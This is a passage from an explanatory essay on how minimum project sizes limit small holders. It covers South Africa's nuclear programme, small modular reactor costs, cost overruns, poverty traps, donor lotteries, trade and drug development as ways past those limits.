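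South Africa's other savings came from limiting its goals. It made fewer than one weapon a year, and in 1985 the government capped the programme at seven, partly because the cost could otherwise escalate. Stumpf thought that modest technical goals had put the project within reach of a reasonably advanced industrial country. He contrasted it with Iraq's programme, which never completed a weapon although it reportedly cost many times as much.

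### What six weapons could buy

In 1978 South Africa's leaders, who did not expect to win a nuclear war, adopted a three-stage plan for their nuclear weapons. First, they would neither confirm nor deny having them. If foreign forces threatened the country's territory, they would privately tell the United States and other powers about the weapons, and if nobody intervened, they would announce the weapons or test one. Stumpf says the plan never went beyond its first stage. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the weapons as "the last card in a political bluff". Roger Jardine of the African National Congress disagreed, believing the apartheid government would have used them to defend itself.

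The evidence that South Africa's nuclear weapons deterred anyone is thin. Some South African officials believed that foreign intelligence had noticed activity at an old test site in the 1980s, and that Western governments then pressed the Soviet Union and Cuba to withdraw from Angola. But the Cold War was ending, which could explain the withdrawal equally well.

In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020), who inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that it had little purpose and little military support. Because of a design fault, it delivered no usable weapon between 1982 and 1988, when the government felt most threatened. A larger programme might have had another design to fall back on.

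Six weapons could not bring parity with the United States and the Soviet Union, which had about 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that parity matters little, because a state deters an attack once it can threaten more damage than the attacker will accept. If he was right, the first few weapons bring most of the benefit, and a small state can get far more security than the size of its arsenal would suggest.

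Waltz's argument holds only if the weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets, and the cost of ensuring this depends on the rival. Britain gave up its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 because it had become too expensive and too vulnerable. It then bought Polaris missiles from the United States, paying a 5% surcharge towards their development. After the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow, Britain spent about £1 billion on an upgrade to get past them. The rival's spending had raised Britain's minimum outlay, as in Sutton's theory.

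South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before it faced such costs. By 1989 the weapons were an obstacle to its return to the international community, and President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled.

### Large reactors and small ones

A large nuclear power reactor produces about 1,100 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly a million homes. Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 MW, and their makers hope to build most of the parts in factories and make many reactors to the same design.

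The case for large reactors is that many costs rise more slowly than output. If the six-tenths rule held for reactors, a 300 MW reactor would cost 68% more per kilowatt than a 1,100 MW one. A large plant also needs fewer operators and guards per unit of electricity.

One argument for small reactors is that they fit small grids. Grid operators avoid relying on a single unit for more than about a tenth of their supply, because it may shut down without warning. A 1,100 MW reactor is therefore too large for a country that needs 3,000 MW, however cheap its electricity. A small reactor also requires less money at once and should take less time to build, which reduces the interest on the loans.

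The other hope is that small reactors get cheaper as more of them are built. Under the six-tenths rule, halving a reactor's size raises its cost per kilowatt by 32%. The same total capacity then takes twice as many reactors, which gives the builder one extra doubling of experience. If large reactors get cheaper with repetition at the same rate, each doubling of the number built must cut the cost by 24% for small ones to break even, whatever the two sizes. If large reactors don't get cheaper at all, small ones can catch up with slower learning, provided that customers order enough of them. At 10% per doubling, the 300 MW reactor would need about 31 units to match the large one.

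Nuclear power has often become more expensive as builders gained experience. Repeating a few standard designs seems to help, and South Korea's construction costs fell as it did so. This gives some support for building in series, but South Korea's reactors were large, so the result may not hold for small ones.

### The Utah utilities' reactor

The American company NuScale developed the first small modular reactor design that US regulators certified. It planned its first plant, in Idaho, with the Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), a group of mostly small public utilities in western states. None could have afforded a large reactor, so they subscribed to shares of the plant.

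UAMPS cut the plant from 12 modules to six in July 2021, according to NRECA (2023), an association of rural electric cooperatives. The smaller plant was to have a capacity of 462 MW. In January 2023 NuScale raised the target price of its electricity from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, Utility Dive reported. IEEFA, a research institute critical of the project, attributed most of the increase to the estimated construction cost, which had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The new estimate came to $20,139 per kilowatt, which IEEFA considered about as expensive as the two large reactors then under construction at Vogtle in Georgia.

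NuScale and UAMPS's project needed subscribers for 80% of its output by February 2024, but the two abandoned it in November 2023. *Biden's clean energy agenda suffers a big blow* (McDermott and Daly, 2023) reports that most prospective subscribers were unwilling to bear the risks of a first-of-a-kind plant, although the federal government had spent more than $600 million since 2014 and approved up to $1.4 billion more.

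Each module was small, but the first buyers still had to finance a whole plant and bear the risks of a new design. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that small reactors could not overcome economies of scale. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, blamed the cancellation on customers' reluctance to go first. Both explanations fit, since a higher price also makes it harder to find a first buyer. UAMPS's *Project archive* describes the unfinished licence application as mature enough for later projects to use as a model, which may lower the next buyer's costs.

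### Ontario's four reactors

Provincially owned Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first of four planned 300 MW reactors at Darlington. The province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four in May 2025. *Ontario Building the First Small Modular Reactor in the G7*, a web page from the provincial politician Paul Calandra, gives C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion for systems that all four will share.

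That leaves C$13.2 billion for the other three, or C$4.4 billion each, which is 28% less than the first. To reach that average, costs would have to fall by about 19% with each doubling of the number built. This is slower than the 24% that small reactors need if large ones improve at the same rate, but much faster than one would expect from nuclear power's record.

| Project | Capacity | Estimated or actual cost | Cost per kilowatt |
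|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale in Idaho, earlier estimate | 462 MW | $5.3 billion | $11,500 |
| NuScale in Idaho, 2023 estimate | 462 MW | $9.3 billion | $20,100 |
| Darlington, first reactor and shared systems | 300 MW | C$7.7 billion ($5.4 billion) | $18,000 |
| Darlington, all four reactors | 1,200 MW | C$20.9 billion ($15 billion) | $12,500 |
| Vogtle, two large reactors | 2,234 MW | About $35 billion | $15,700 |

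The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different years and treat interest and inflation differently. Only the Vogtle figure is for a finished plant. Estimates for building the same design again range from about $8,300 to $10,400 per kilowatt, excluding interest.

The Darlington figures are already out of date. In November 2026 OPG announced that the first reactor would miss its October 2030 start date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). OPG expects to finish most of a new estimate by mid-2027. It attributed the problem to the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, which was still working on the engineering during construction. A spokesman for the designer also pointed to inflation, geopolitical risks and problems in procurement and construction.

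Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, reports that several senior engineers had left and that the designer was also pursuing other projects, including one in Tennessee. Building in series requires many orders, but orders that arrive before the first design is complete compete for the same engineers.

### The evidence on unit size

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from household appliances to nuclear power. They call a technology "granular" if its units are small, cheap and easy to replicate, and "lumpy" if they are large, expensive and hard to divide. They plotted the size or cost of one unit against measures such as speed of adoption, service life and the rate at which costs fall.

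Smaller units did better on all of these measures. They spread faster from 1% to 50% of their market, and their costs fell more with each doubling of the number built, even excluding the savings from making each unit larger. But unit cost explains only about a fifth of the variation in the speed of adoption, and unit size explains only a third of the variation in these cost reductions. The comparisons also leave out other influences, such as profitability. Cars were relatively small units that spread slowly, because they needed new roads and new ways of living.

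Builders learn faster with small units partly because they repeat the work more often. A gigawatt of capacity takes between three and four 300 MW reactors, or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. Building the first gigawatt therefore gives a builder fewer than two doublings of experience with reactors, but more than 21 with panels. If each doubling cut costs by 10% in both cases, the last reactor would cost 17% less than the first, and the last panel 89% less.

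Small, cheap units may still have to be made in very large factories. Wilson and colleagues cite a study that attributes over a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012 to roughly tenfold increases in the output of the factories that make them. In American coal power, larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in costs between 1908 and 1970. A village can buy a single solar panel at a price that reflects the scale of the factories, but a country that wants its own panel industry faces a minimum efficient scale, much as a chipmaker does.

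### Overruns

An indivisible project is also more likely to exceed its budget. Wilson and colleagues examined 350 electricity projects and found that the risk of an overrun tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall with size for solar and wind farms. A larger solar farm mostly has more of the same panels, so its builders face few new problems.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the average cost overrun for each type of project. A group with only the budgeted amount could pay just part of the average final cost.

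| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Part of the final cost that the original budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 39% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 45% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 57% |
| Rail | 39% | 72% |
| Wind power | 13% | 88% |
| Solar power | 1% | 99% |

A small group can use the average overrun to decide how large a reserve to hold, but not to judge which technology is cheaper, since the overrun compares each project with its own estimate. A group that can only just afford a reactor's budget will probably run out of money before the reactor produces anything. This happened even to large utilities in South Carolina, which abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. A solar farm that runs out of money halfway through construction still produces about half the planned electricity.

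Overruns therefore raise the minimum spending an indivisible project requires well above its advertised price. Flyvbjerg advises planning slowly and then building quickly, preferably by repeating a standard part. Barnard (2026) argues in *Ontario's SMR Is Late And Over Budget. The Failure Was Predictable* that OPG reversed this order at Darlington by starting construction before the engineering was ready. If so, better planning could have reduced the overrun without changing the reactor's size.

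### When small units do not add up

A thousand small generators can replace one large one if the grid can carry their electricity and they produce it when people need it. A group with 1% of the money can then have about 1% of the capacity. But Wilson and colleagues found no small substitute for long-haul flights, or for making steel and cement. A solar lantern also gives a household much less than a grid connection does, although both count as access to electricity.

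A crewed Moon landing is also indivisible, since two rockets that each get halfway do not add up to a landing. Part of the cost depends on how quickly a country wants to land. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, the United States spent about $290 billion up to its first landing in 1969, in 2025 dollars, and will have spent about $105 billion on Artemis by a landing planned for 2028. The slower programme costs 36% as much, but still far more than most countries would pay. A country with less money can choose another goal, such as a robotic landing, which India achieved in 2023 for about $75 million.

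A circular particle collider needs a minimum size to reach a given energy with the magnets available. The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, steers protons with magnets around a 27-kilometre ring. The highest energy of a proton, in billions of electronvolts, is about 0.3 times the strength of the magnets in tesla times the radius of the bends in metres. With magnets of 8.3 tesla and a radius of 2,800 metres, this gives about 7,000 billion electronvolts. A ring a tenth as large with the same magnets would reach 700 billion. Ten such rings would produce more collisions than one, but the protons in each would still reach only 700 billion electronvolts.

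The collider cost about 4.6 billion Swiss francs, not counting the detectors, even though CERN reused the tunnel of an earlier machine. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954, when none of them alone could keep up with American physics. Member states share its costs roughly in proportion to their national incomes, so a member with 1% of the group's income pays about 1% of the budget, but its physicists can work on the whole machine. They can also learn from every result, because a discovery, like a design, can serve all the members at once.

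The United States tried to build the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been larger than CERN's collider, mostly with its own money. Few foreign governments contributed. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the country had spent about $2 billion and the estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion.

Sharing is harder when members must decide jointly how to use what they buy. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The allies could have divided the cost as CERN's members do, but they could not agree on who would control the weapons, and the plan lapsed within a few years.

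## Ways past a minimum size

A small holder that finds no partners, or cannot agree with them on how to use what they buy, can save until it has enough for the minimum or gamble what it has for a chance of winning the full price. It can also leave the project to someone else and buy the output or supply one part.

### Saving up

A holder whose funds cover a quarter of a project's cost and grow by 5% a year can pay for it after about 28 years if the cost stays the same. If the cost also grows by 5% a year, the funds will still cover only a quarter of it after a century. The table shows the wait for other rates of change in the cost, and for a holder that starts with only 1% of the cost.

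| Yearly change in the cost | Wait with a quarter of the cost | Wait with 1% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% | 14 years | 46 years |
| None | 28 years | 94 years |
| Rises by 2% | 48 years | 159 years |
| Rises by 4% | 145 years | 481 years |
| Rises by 5% | Never | Never |

New income shortens the wait considerably. If the project costs 100 units and the holder of 25 units adds 2 a year from its earnings, it can pay for the project after 16 years instead of 28.

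Meanwhile, if the project earns 10% of its price each year, the rival that already has it will collect almost three times that price before the small holder starts. If the small holder has a 2% chance each year of losing all its savings to a war, a theft or a bad investment, it has a 57% chance of still having them after 28 years. Waiting works best when the project's cost is falling and the project will still be worth having later.

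### Savings that shrink

All of this assumes that a small sum grows as fast as a large one. Suppose instead that a household's tools and animals lose a tenth of their value every year. A household living on casual labour can put 3 units a year into replacing them. With assets of 50 units or more, it can run its own business and put in 12.

A household that starts with 50 units has 57 the next year and climbs towards 120, while one that starts with 49 has 47.1 and sinks towards 30. A household that starts with nothing also ends up near 30, because at that level it replaces exactly what it loses. It never reaches 50, however patient it is. Economists call this a poverty trap.

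In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues looked for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh. Productive assets there, such as land and animals, clustered around $15 and $35,000 per household (adjusted for local prices), with very few households in between. That could mean that people in the gap move out of it quickly, or that the villages contain two different kinds of people. To tell which, a researcher has to track households that land in the gap.

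BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, gave the poorest women, from more than 3,000 households, training and a choice of assets worth about $490, and 91% chose a cow. A random draw decided which 20 of 40 areas got the programme in 2007, and the other 20 waited several years. The researchers followed about 6,000 very poor households from both groups, some of them until 2018.

The estimated threshold was $504, slightly more than the price of a cow. About two thirds of the recipients ended up above it because they already owned a little. Over the next four years, households above the threshold increased their assets by 16% on average, while those below it lost 14%. Most of those below had missed it by only about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a cattle shed.

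Balboni and colleagues think this is because a cow earns too little without equipment such as a cart. A cart lets a family sell milk at a distant market for a better price. Families without one may have trouble feeding the cow and end up selling it. Nobody in these villages rents out a cart for one day a week, and the poorest cannot borrow to buy one.

After 11 years, the asset gap between the two groups had grown by more than $540, mostly in land, and the families that started above the threshold also consumed more.

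BRAC gave out cows by a random draw, but cart ownership was not random, so families just above the threshold may have differed in other ways. Two checks make it less likely that such differences explain the results. In areas still waiting for cows, the assets of families with the same small starting differences did not diverge. Families that had some schooling or saved more also had lower thresholds, and crossing a family's own threshold predicted growth even among families that started with equal assets. Elsewhere, studies of Ethiopian herders and of some villages in Kenya and Madagascar found thresholds, but several others found none.

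If the threshold is real, saving is a poor way to cross it. In the areas without the programme, only 3% of the poorest households reached the assets of a typical middle-class household within four years. The families who escaped poverty did so because someone gave them a cow. A holder without such help has to find another way to cross the threshold.

### Betting for the whole price

Suppose a holder has 2 units and a project costs 10. If it stakes everything in a fair lottery for 10 units, it has a 20% chance of being able to buy the project. On average it gets a fifth of a project, which is what its 2 units would buy if the project could be divided. The same is true of any holding up to the project's cost, because a fair bet gives a holder of x units a chance of x/L at a project that costs L.

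Lotteries can restore proportional influence on average. In the earlier example, with 90 and 10 units and lumps of 12, the small holder could not buy a lump, but it can bet its 10 units for a five in six chance of one. The large holder can buy seven lumps and bet its leftover 6 units for an even chance of an eighth. The small holder's expected number of lumps is then 10% of the expected total.

The idea goes back to Ng (1965), *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* Cautious people who buy insurance should avoid lotteries, but many buy both, which Ng explained by pointing out that some purchases are indivisible. The economist Larry Jones wrote a note on the same idea, *indivisibilities and lotteries*, but dropped it when he learned that Ng had already made the argument. Jones also found that the very poor and the very rich do not gamble.

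A shopper who wants a $500 freezer shows why. Suppose her satisfaction is the square root of what she spends on other things, in hundreds of dollars, plus one point if she owns a freezer. With $900, she gets three points whether or not she buys it. If she stakes $275 on a 55% chance of $500 and buys the freezer if she wins, she has $625 for other things either way. That is worth 2.5 points, and the freezer adds 0.55 points on average, so the bet raises her average total to 3.05. On these figures, betting helps only someone with between $625 and $1,125. A poorer shopper needs the money for other things, and a richer one buys the freezer without betting.

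Bailey and colleagues objected in 1980 that a shopper with good credit could buy the freezer now and pay for it later, so she would have no reason to gamble. According to *Do Consumers Gamble to Convexify?* (Crossley, Low and Smith, 2013), Hartley and Farrell answered in 2002 by showing that gambling can still make sense if borrowing costs more than savings earn, or if people discount the future at a different rate from the market. The objection is weaker still for influence, because a lender wants repayment in money and a project that yields mainly influence may not produce any.

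Shulman (2014), in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, proposed that small charitable donors exchange a donation for a 1/n chance of giving n times as much. He thought the costs would be modest, and lowest for donors who used risky investments instead of casinos.

Shulman then organised a lottery for donors with Paul Christiano, who later wrote the post on strategy-stealing. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050, and each person's chance of deciding where the whole sum went was proportional to their contribution. The winner, chosen in January 2017 using a random number published by an American government agency, had put in $5,050. By January 2023 the prize in a successor lottery had reached $2 million.

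Choosing a charity often takes a donor the same amount of work whether the gift is large or small. Benjamin Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016) gives the example of a donor with $5,000 who needs five hours to pick a good charity. If she exchanges it for a one in ten chance of directing $50,000, she gives the same amount on average but spends an average of half an hour on research, since she only does it if she wins. With the larger sum, she could also justify researching for longer. The winner might also be able to fund a new charity that needs its full starting budget at once, when no single donor could pay for it.

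### Who takes the other side

A holder of 2 units can gamble for 10 only if somebody else puts up the other 8 and is ready to lose them one time in five. Casinos and state lotteries do this for a fee. If the house returns 95% of the stakes on average, the holder's chance of winning falls from 20% to 19%. If a lottery pays out half of what it collects, the chance falls to 10%, and the holder has lost half its expected influence before the project starts. Taxes on winnings reduce that influence further.

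Christiano's terms were better. His own charitable fund backed the lottery and originally offered a 1% chance of directing $99,000 for each $1,000, so the fee was 1%. The fund could offer this because the sums were small for it and the donors trusted Christiano to follow their instructions.

Larger bets are harder to place. A group with $500 million that wants to build a $20 billion tunnel would have to bet its money for a 2.5% chance of winning the full price, which requires a counterparty that can pay out $19.5 billion. Few counterparties could pay that much, and the larger rival is one of them.

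A rival that only wants output might just consider betting everything against a small holder at fair odds, but one that wants influence over the small holder would refuse. Take the holders of 90 and 10 units again, with a fixed cost of 10. Without a bet, the small holder produces nothing and the rival produces 80. If they bet, one of them ends up with all 100 units and produces 90, since only one party pays the fixed cost. The small holder then produces 9 on average and the rival 81, so both gain. But the rival's expected share of output falls from 100% to 90%, and it accepts a one in ten chance of losing everything.

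Small holders can also bet against one another. Five holders with 2 units each can pool them and draw lots for the 10. They need to trust whoever holds the money, but they don't have to agree on what the winner does with it. Savings clubs in many countries, known in the Caribbean as susus, work similarly. If ten members each pay in $100 a month and a different member collects the $1,000 each month, nobody waits longer than they would saving alone, and the average wait falls from ten months to five and a half.

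### Losing

The holder of 2 units has an 80% chance of losing everything. How much that matters depends on how many other groups share its aims. If a hundred groups with the same aims each bet 2 units on separate draws, about 20 of them will win, and the number will rarely fall below 12 or rise above 28. Together they will almost certainly get close to their proportional share. If only one group holds those aims, there is an 80% chance that nobody will act on them.

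Such a bet is more attractive in charity, since a losing donor's favourite cause may still get money from others. Hoffman warns donors not to rely on this, and advises entering only if the bet would be worth taking even if every other participant wanted to spend the winnings on a sports car.

Even a group that cares only about its own influence may value the first units of influence more than later ones. Suppose the group values influence in proportion to its square root, and could spend its 2 units on an ordinary use that yields one unit of influence per unit spent. The gamble is then better only if the project yields more than five times as much influence per unit as the ordinary use. If the group valued influence in direct proportion to its amount, the gamble would be better whenever the project yielded more per unit than the ordinary use.

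A group can keep some of its resources in reserve, but this lowers its chance of getting the project. If it keeps 0.5 of its 2 units and bets the other 1.5, its chance falls from 20% to 15%.

Losing everything is also less permanent for a holder with an income. The trapped household with 30 units could bet them all for a 60% chance of having 50. If it wins, its holdings grow towards 120. If it loses, it goes back to casual labour, rebuilds about 20 units in ten years and can bet again, now with a 40% chance of reaching 50. An endowment or a small party in a war lives on what it already has, so it cannot replace its stake that way.

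One win may not be enough. If the necessary budget triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending was due to do in 2026, and the holder's money doesn't grow, the holder has to win a one-in-three bet every year to keep up. The chance of winning five in a row is 0.4%. The holder's average budget still equals a proportional share, but nearly all of that average comes from winning every bet, which will almost certainly not happen.

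### Do people bet this way?

Crossley and colleagues tested Ng's idea with the British Household Panel Survey, which recorded gambling wins, inheritances and purchases of expensive household goods. If people gamble because they are close to affording something, winners should spend more of their windfall on such goods than heirs do, but only among people who have trouble borrowing. Among people likely to be short of credit, the effect of an inheritance on these purchases was less than 15% of the effect of a gambling win of the same size. Among everyone else, the two had the same effect.

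If people simply treated winnings as money for treats, we would expect the same pattern among those with good credit. Crossley and colleagues also looked at lottery players who had not won much and then received some other windfall. Those short of credit spent more of it on household goods than non-players did, so the player's situation seems to matter, not the source of the money. The researchers do not think this explains all gambling, since plenty of people with no credit problems gamble too.

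*How Important are Investment Indivisibilities for Development?* (Kaboski, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in three Ugandan towns with few banks. The 1,048 participants chose between a 50% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $476, which was about ten months' income for a typical household. The riskier lottery was worth slightly less on average, $47.60 against $49, but 27% chose it.

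The safer option was also a gamble, so the experiment does not show how many people would have given up a certain sum. People who chose the option with the larger prize were wealthier on average, had 28% more business assets and more often said they would use credit to invest in a business. The wealth difference fits the researchers' model, in which people too poor to afford the project even after winning the large prize have no reason to choose that option. The differences between the groups were small, though, and explain only a little of who chose which option.

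The researchers told people the true odds of winning the small prize but raised the odds of the large one without telling them, so that 78 people won it. Small-prize winners bought livestock and stock for their shops, while large-prize winners spent about 73% of the money on land, by the researchers' preferred estimate. After 18 months, the large-prize winners still had more land and business assets than those who had lost, but their incomes and consumption had not risen measurably. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a sizeable gain or no gain.

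Some of the return probably came from the price of land, which rose about 2% a month. This matters for shares because land is also in fixed supply, so a winner can only get it from someone else. Kaboski and colleagues simulated households that could borrow up to a quarter of the value of their capital. Incomes rose by 23% if people could buy more capital at a constant price, but if the supply was fixed, the price rose until nobody was better off. Lotteries for harbours, broadcasting licences or council seats would have the same problem. They can change who holds these things, but if many small holders bet, the price rises and each must win more to buy one.

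### Buying the output

Renting lets people use small amounts of something that can only be bought whole. A Bangladeshi family that could have rented a cart for one day a week would not have needed to own one. Countries do the same on a larger scale when they import what they are too small to make.

Being small does not seem to lower a country's income the way it raises a steel mill's costs. *Small States, Small Problems?* (2000), by the economists William Easterly and Aart Kraay, compared states of fewer than a million people with larger ones. Allowing for region, the small states had higher incomes per person and grew no more slowly, though their growth was more volatile, partly because they depended more on trade. Andrew Rose's *Size Really Doesn't Matter* (2006) looked at some 200 countries over forty years and found little connection between population and income, health or education.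 Small countries traded more but otherwise did not differ systematically from larger ones.

Both results are averages over existing countries, and a territory too small to support itself may never have become independent. That would make the averages understate the disadvantages of being small. Small countries also still face fixed costs. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg found in 1998 that government consumption takes a larger share of income in smaller countries, as we would expect if a parliament or a diplomatic service costs about the same for any population.

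Trade lets a small country get past a minimum efficient scale as both a buyer and a seller. It can buy aircraft from a factory that serves the world, and it can host a factory far larger than its own people need. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, and a single smelter there makes about 350,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, roughly what 40 million people use at the world's average rate. Icelanders get wages, taxes and payments for electricity, but the smelter's American owner, Alcoa, decides whether it stays open.

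Renting can give a small holder the product of a large project without the influence that comes from owning it. For example, if a ferry crossing costs $50 and a tunnel crossing costs the tunnel's owner $10, competition between two tunnel companies will push the fare close to $10, and a passenger will save about $40 compared with the ferry. A company with the only tunnel can charge $49 for the same crossing. Nearly all of the gain then goes to the owner, who can invest it in the next tunnel. A small holder that rents may therefore consume in proportion to its resources and still see its share of wealth shrink.

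The owner may also refuse to supply, as has happened to customers of chip factories and AI developers. In March 2021 India held back exports of covid-19 vaccine when infections rose at home. Its factories were due to supply many poorer countries, which could not find another supplier at short notice.

A second buyer or seller is the best protection. When Iceland extended its fishing limits in 1952, British trawler owners stopped Icelandic boats from landing fish in Britain, until then Iceland's main market. Iceland sold fish to the Soviet Union instead, and the ban ended in 1956 with the new limits still in place. This worked because fish is easy to sell elsewhere and a great power was glad to help.

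People can also get past a minimum size by pooling their money or buying shares in a project. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects some people to live off capital by owning shares once human labour has lost its value. Both methods need partners who keep their side of the bargain.

### Doing one part

Some projects have stages with very different minimum sizes. A small team can discover a promising drug, but testing it on thousands of patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

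Small companies do a large share of the early work on new drugs. In *The importance of new companies for drug discovery* (2010), Robert Kneller traced the inventors of 252 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2007. Established pharmaceutical companies discovered 58% of them. Biotechnology companies discovered 18% and took over another 16% that universities had discovered. Most of these biotechnology companies were young and small, though a few, such as Amgen, had grown large. The data company IQVIA later found that almost two thirds of the drugs launched in 2018 began in small companies, which it defines by limits on sales and research spending.

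The price a small company gets for its part of a project depends on how many companies want to buy it. Suppose a compound has a one in ten chance of becoming a drug worth $6 billion, and the trials cost $300 million on average. The compound is then worth $300 million to a company that can pay for the trials and survive a failure. A firm with $50 million can do neither. If several large companies bid, it may get close to $300 million, but a single bidder could offer a fraction of that. By selling, the firm gives up a small chance of a large prize for a certain sum.

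Pharmasset, which had fewer than a hundred employees, developed sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most cases of hepatitis C. Gilead Sciences, a much larger company, agreed in 2011 to buy Pharmasset for about $11 billion and launched the drug two years later at $84,000 per course of treatment. Pharmasset had considered a price of about $36,000, according to documents that a US Senate investigation published in 2015. Gilead sold more than $10 billion of the drug in its first full year.

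Whether Pharmasset's owners kept their influence depends on the kind they wanted. They received $11 billion, far more than their original outlay, and could spend it on anything, which is flexible influence in Christiano's sense. But they gave up any say over who could afford the drug. Gilead charged Egypt about $900 for the same course of treatment, so the price a patient paid depended largely on the drug owner's choice.

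A contract can preserve some of the smaller partner's say. Gilead was itself the small party when it discovered the flu drug Tamiflu, and in 1996 it licensed the drug to the Swiss company Roche in return for royalties. In 2005, as governments began stockpiling Tamiflu against a possible pandemic, Gilead accused Roche of having neglected the drug and gave notice to end the licence. The two settled within months, and Roche paid Gilead $62.5 million and accepted joint committees to oversee manufacturing and sales. Gilead could threaten to end the licence because it had kept the patents.
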